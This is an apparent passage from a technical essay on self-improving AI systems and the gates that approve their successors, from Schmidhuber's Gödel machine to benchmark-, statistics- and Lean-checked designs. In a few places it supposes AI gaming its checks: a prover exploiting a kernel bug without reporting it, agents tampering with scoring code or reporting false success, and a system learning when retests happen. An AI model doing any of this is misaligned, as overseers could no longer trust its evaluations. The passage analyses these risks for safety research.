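The record also includes only bugs that somebody disclosed. Hulin, Kumar, Gopinathan, Chen and Trail of Bits all reported what they found, so the developers could fix the code. A prover that used a bug to get a successor installed would gain nothing by reporting it.

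## What self-improving systems check before they change themselves

A system can face the Löbian obstacle only if it must prove something about the decisions its successor will make. Schmidhuber (2003) designed such a system in *Gödel Machines*, ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the obstacle. Researchers have since built several self-improving systems named after Schmidhuber's, but these test their changes instead of proving anything about them.

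### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The solver acts in the world and collects rewards. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's software and a proof that the rewrite is worth making. A rewrite can replace either program.

The searcher works from axioms about the machine's hardware, initial software, environment and rewards. Another axiom defines utility, usually as the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. The searcher tries short programs that write proofs. The programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "append axiom n" or "apply rule k to lines m and n", so they can't add an invalid line. One instruction copies part of the machine's current memory into the proof as a fact, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find its output.

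Before it switches to new software, the machine needs a proof of a target theorem:

utility if it switches at time t₁ > utility if it does not switch at time t₁.

If the machine doesn't switch, its old software keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. The theorem therefore implies that making the present rewrite is better than waiting for another one, and Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. Once the machine has the proof, a checking routine confirms that t₁ hasn't passed and transfers control to the new software, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

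Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but they also have to be sound, at least for claims about utility. A consistent set of axioms could include the false claim that the battery never runs down, and the machine might then adopt a rewrite that it has proved to be good but that drains the battery.

Schmidhuber gives doubling the proof searcher's speed as an example of a rewrite that may be easy to prove worthwhile. The new machine would find later rewrites sooner, which helps if they are good but does harm sooner if they are bad. To prove the target theorem in the obvious way, the machine has to infer "this rewrite is useful" from "the new searcher will have proved this rewrite useful", for rewrites it hasn't found yet. That inference requires □φ → φ, the same step A1 couldn't take about A0.

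Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the target theorem already accounts for later self-changes that might be destructive, because the utility of switching includes the effects of everything the new software will go on to do to itself. This correctly describes what the theorem means, but it doesn't show that the machine can prove the theorem for a successor that also acts on proofs. He accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, for instance because its axioms are too weak. Löb's theorem identifies an important group of these improvements. The machine may add axioms that follow from its existing ones, which would shorten some proofs but wouldn't make any new theorem provable.

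Fallenstein and Soares studied agents with a very similar design in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (2014) and ran into the Löbian obstacle. They expected such an agent to leave most of its architecture unchanged most of the time, and they showed that their agent could justify such minor changes under certain assumptions about the outside world.

Some rewrites need no reflection. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the highest possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. New software that only presses the lever makes no later decisions that need judging, and the old proof searcher could find nothing that earns more, so both sides of the target theorem are easy to work out. The machine might delete its proof searcher, which would end its self-improvement.

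The search is also far too slow. The searcher gives longer proof-writing programs less time, so a program 100 bits long gets about one part in 10³⁰ of the total. The machine could replace this searcher with a better one, but the slow searcher would first have to find the replacement and prove it worthwhile. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a Gödel machine wasn't feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived. Those agents can suggest sensible rewrites without trying every short program. But the systems built from them don't require a proof of the target theorem, so they aren't Gödel machines in Schmidhuber's sense.

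### Benchmarks in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep the self-rewriting but no longer require a proof before each change. They argue that in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, giving a coding agent a new testing tool might seem useful, but whether it helps depends on the language model using it, and the tool might confuse the model.

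Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. Only the code changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more tasks if it does well.

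After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the test tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains weren't specific to one language model, since the first SWE-bench agent solved 19.0% and the best one 59.5% when the researchers ran them on a newer model.

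A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it is no better than its parent. This was deliberate. At rounds 4 and 56 the system produced agents that scored worse than their parents, but later agents descended from them beat all earlier ones. A gate meant to keep out bad successors would have to be stricter. Here a bad agent could do little harm, because every agent ran in a sandbox with a time limit.

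Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't rewrite the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The criteria for accepting new agents therefore stay fixed, and no agent has to prove anything about what a later one will accept.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists two more systems inspired by the Gödel machine. Gödel Agent changes its own program while running. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. This rating comes closer to Schmidhuber's concern with later changes, but it is an estimate from test results.

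### A certificate with an error budget

Benchmark scores are noisy, so a system that tries many changes will sometimes accept one that makes it worse but scored well by chance. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits the chance of accepting even one such change during a whole run. Before each confirmation test, the system freezes the current version, the candidate and the scoring rule, then compares the two versions on fresh test items.

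The kth test has an error allowance αₖ, and the allowances add up to at most δ. If every test is valid, the chance that the system ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ. One possible schedule is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)), the same series that the earlier discussion of probability used for a chain of approvals. A test uses up its allowance even if the change fails it.

One version of the test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets, on each test item, that the candidate will do better than the current version. The system accepts the kth candidate if the gambler ever reaches 1/αₖ dollars. If the candidate is no better on average, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching that amount is at most αₖ. With δ at 5%, the gambler must reach 40 dollars for the first candidate and 2,200 for the tenth.

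The amount of testing grows much more slowly than those figures suggest. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simpler test with a fixed sample size. By that formula, about 236,000 paired comparisons give a true improvement of one percentage point a 90% chance of acceptance on the first attempt, and about 631,000 do so on the thousandth. A long chain of approvals is therefore still practical if noise is the only problem and fresh test items are easy to obtain, but the formula doesn't help if nobody can score the successors correctly.

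In one experiment, the researchers simulated 2,000 runs in which a system adjusted the settings of a numerical method over 40 rounds. When the system relied only on a quick comparison of eight test items, with no confirmation test, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was no improvement. The researchers also tried their procedure on a small image-recognition network. It certified one new checkpoint (a saved state of the network) and then rejected a candidate trained from it. They describe this as a demonstration that the procedure can run, not as evidence about error rates over long periods.

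The certificate is much weaker than Schmidhuber's target theorem because it compares average scores on one stated objective and doesn't cover the system's whole future. The gate is fixed here too, since no candidate may change the protected layer, which consists of the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget. Wu and colleagues say that changing this layer would need a separate argument.

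### What Lean checks in a self-modifying Lean agent

In the system that Li and colleagues built, Lean checks the agents' proofs, not the changes to the agents. The agents can't edit the fixed runtime, which contains Lean, the scoring code and the problems. The rest of the system is a workspace that they can rewrite completely, including the code that makes further changes. Once a rewritten agent has passed a few basic tests of whether it runs, it attempts 76 problems. The runtime uses Lean to check whether each proof proves the stated theorem, and the agent's score is the number that do.

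One rewritten agent passed the basic tests but then solved only about 13% of its problems, whereas the original agent had solved about 37% of the starting set. Lean had accepted every proof that counted towards the new agent's score, but the change still made the agent worse.

Over 15 generations, the agents went from solving 12.7% of 244 held-out problems to solving 45.1%, though not steadily. In that run, the system replaced problems with harder ones as the agents improved. With a fixed set of problems, the better of two agents tested reached 32.0%. These figures come from single runs, and a system designed by people has reached 99.2% on the same kind of problem with a different language model. The agents mostly learned to write a whole proof, read Lean's error messages and try again. They also built tools to check that a lemma existed before citing it.

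The agents write code that runs close to the scoring code, so the researchers took precautions against cheating. The runtime ignores what an agent reports about its own success, rejects proofs containing "sorry", runs the agent's code in separate processes and undoes any tampering it detects. These are ordinary software protections, and nobody has proved that they work. The experiments used Lean 4.30.0, which predates the releases that fixed the kernel bugs of July and August 2026.

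Lean could check a modification only if somebody stated a theorem about it, such as "the new agent solves every problem the old one solved". That would be hard here because there is no fixed function for the theorem to describe. The agent's workflow depends on a remote language model whose answers vary even at the setting meant to make them repeatable.

### A gate can't accept all improvements and nothing else

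A self-improving system that checks changes with benchmarks accepts some bad ones, and one that requires proofs rejects some good ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check can avoid both kinds of error for every possible program.

Their gate V takes the code of the current program p and a candidate q, and always stops and outputs yes or no. In the simplest version, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. A candidate is an improvement if it scores higher than p.

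Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be the following program:

run V on p and q; if V accepts q, output 0; if V rejects q, output 1.

To do this, q needs its own source code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a q exists, by a construction much like the one that produced the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem. V always stops, so it must either accept or reject q. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and V has accepted something that isn't an improvement. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and V has rejected an improvement.

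The result still holds if V tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time. Another program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and follow the more common answer. That program would be a gate that is never wrong, which the result rules out. Keeping V's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate fails even if it only has to find one improvement among the proposals it receives. They formalized their three main theorems in Lean 4. The result doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

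The paper acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new. Once p is fixed, the theorem is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what other programs compute.

#### How this differs from Löb's theorem

The Moser result doesn't apply to a gate that is allowed to reject good changes. A sound gate rejects the program q above and loses one improvement, but it hasn't approved anything bad. This is how a gate that requires and checks proofs behaves.

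Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could eventually list every pair of programs the gate would accept by trying every possible proof. No computer can list every true improvement, because it would have to recognise every program p that never outputs 1, including those that run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a computer could list every improvement by adding the missing ones to the gate's list, which is impossible.

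Löb's theorem limits even gates whose designers accept that some good programs will be rejected. No matter how many good programs Bot is allowed to reject, it still can't approve a copy of itself. An engineer could easily do without the program q, which exists only to defeat the gate, but a system that is supposed to keep improving loses much more if it can't approve a copy of the gate with one variable renamed.

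#### Approved changes that add up to a decline

A gate can avoid both kinds of error if it considers only finitely many proposals and counts only what each program does within a time limit, because it can then run them all. The program q can't make this gate err, because q would have to run the gate, which takes longer than the time limit.

But the time limit can also lead the gate to accept updates that reduce the number of tasks a program can solve. Suppose a program can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the limit, so its measured score is 0. An update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. The measured score rises to 1, while the number of tasks the program can solve, given enough time, falls to 9. After five such updates, the measured score is 5 and the program can solve only those five tasks. Every update was measured correctly and met the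 gate's standard.

The same thing could happen to the Darwin Gödel Machine or a system with a statistical certificate, if its scoring has a time limit. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing again with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss of slow successes caused by the updates. They don't know how fast the decline could become if the system learned when those tests took place.

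### Better search and wider permissions

A self-improving agent may solve more problems than before because it has become better at searching or because its gate now accepts things it used to reject. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates these two explanations with a test case small enough to check completely.

The agent repairs a program that combines four or eight true-or-false inputs through a tree of operators. Every operator starts as AND. The agent can change operators to OR or XOR to match a target table, and a verifier checks every row. Permissions determine which operators the agent may change.

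In an experiment that involved no neural network, Lu compared two ways of searching the permitted programs. One tries them in a fixed order. The other records each input on which a candidate has failed and skips any later candidate that would fail on it too. The second method never skips a correct program, and both methods found one in all 36,864 paired runs. With eight inputs and every operator open to change, the agent could reach 2,187 targets, and the first method called the verifier 1,094 times on average, compared with 10.42 times for the second. That count leaves out the work of deciding which candidates to skip, so it doesn't measure the time saved.

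When the agent could change only the bottom row of operators, it could reach exactly 81 targets, however well it searched. One target it lost was "either the first half of the inputs are all true, or the second half are". The top operator has to stay AND, so the program outputs true only when both halves of the tree do. When the first half of the inputs are all true and the second half are all false, the program should output true, so the second half of the tree must output true on all-false inputs. By the same argument, so must the first half. The program would then wrongly output true when every input is false.

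With a Lean gate, a better language model only improves the search for proofs, so it can't get Bot to approve its own copy. Adding an axiom allows more to be proved, which can change what the gate accepts. Lu also points out that a successor's higher score doesn't prove that it will do better in use, so choosing successors by score needs separate evidence.

### What can be proved about a trained network

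In the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Lean agents, only the code around the language model changes. It is much easier to prove properties of this code than of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Suppose a network suggests a pressure for a pump, and a short function lowers any suggestion that is too high before it reaches the pump. An engineer can prove in Lean that the function's output stays below the pressure limit whatever the network suggests. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds for every retrained or future network, without any reasoning about what those networks might prove. But it covers only what the function can enforce, and the network might still suggest a pressure that is below the limit but wrong for the situation.

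A network's calculation is finite arithmetic, so T can in principle prove what a particular network outputs for a particular input. But a useful safety claim has to cover all inputs. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, too many to check one by one. Many of the properties people care about most, such as honesty, also have no agreed formal statement to prove. Even if someone proved such a claim, further training would change the weights, and the proof would no longer apply.

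Developers therefore approve newly trained models based on tests and human judgment. Wu and colleagues distinguish between approving a checkpoint and approving a training procedure. Evidence that one checkpoint performs well applies to that saved network, but another run of the same procedure, with different random choices, would produce a different network. To approve the procedure, a developer needs results from several runs, and even those don't guarantee that every network it produces will be good.

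Asking one language model for repeated verdicts may add little, because Lu's guarantee for repeated checks doesn't cover correlated ones.

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem with regularly updated prediction models. Wu and colleagues cite 2021 work by Feng and others on rules for approving such updates automatically. If each new model only has to be not much worse than the one before, quality can decline over a series of approvals, an effect known as bio-creep. Also comparing each new model with a fixed earlier one would catch this decline.

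No working system appears to install learned successors based on a machine-checked proof of how they will behave. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) similarly write in their review of the field, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, that practical systems have abandoned the Gödel machine's guarantees in favour of statistical approximations. Their general judgment does not come from a search for exceptions, so one may exist. On present evidence, the Löbian obstacle has not stopped any working learned system, because none has used the kind of proof it blocks.

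Three systems from earlier sections come close to being an AI that uses a proof assistant to approve its successors. Ye and colleagues' optimizer installs functions, but those functions don't approve anything. Kumar and Fallenstein's Botworld agent was still unfinished in 2017. Milawa replaces its own checker but contains no learned parts.
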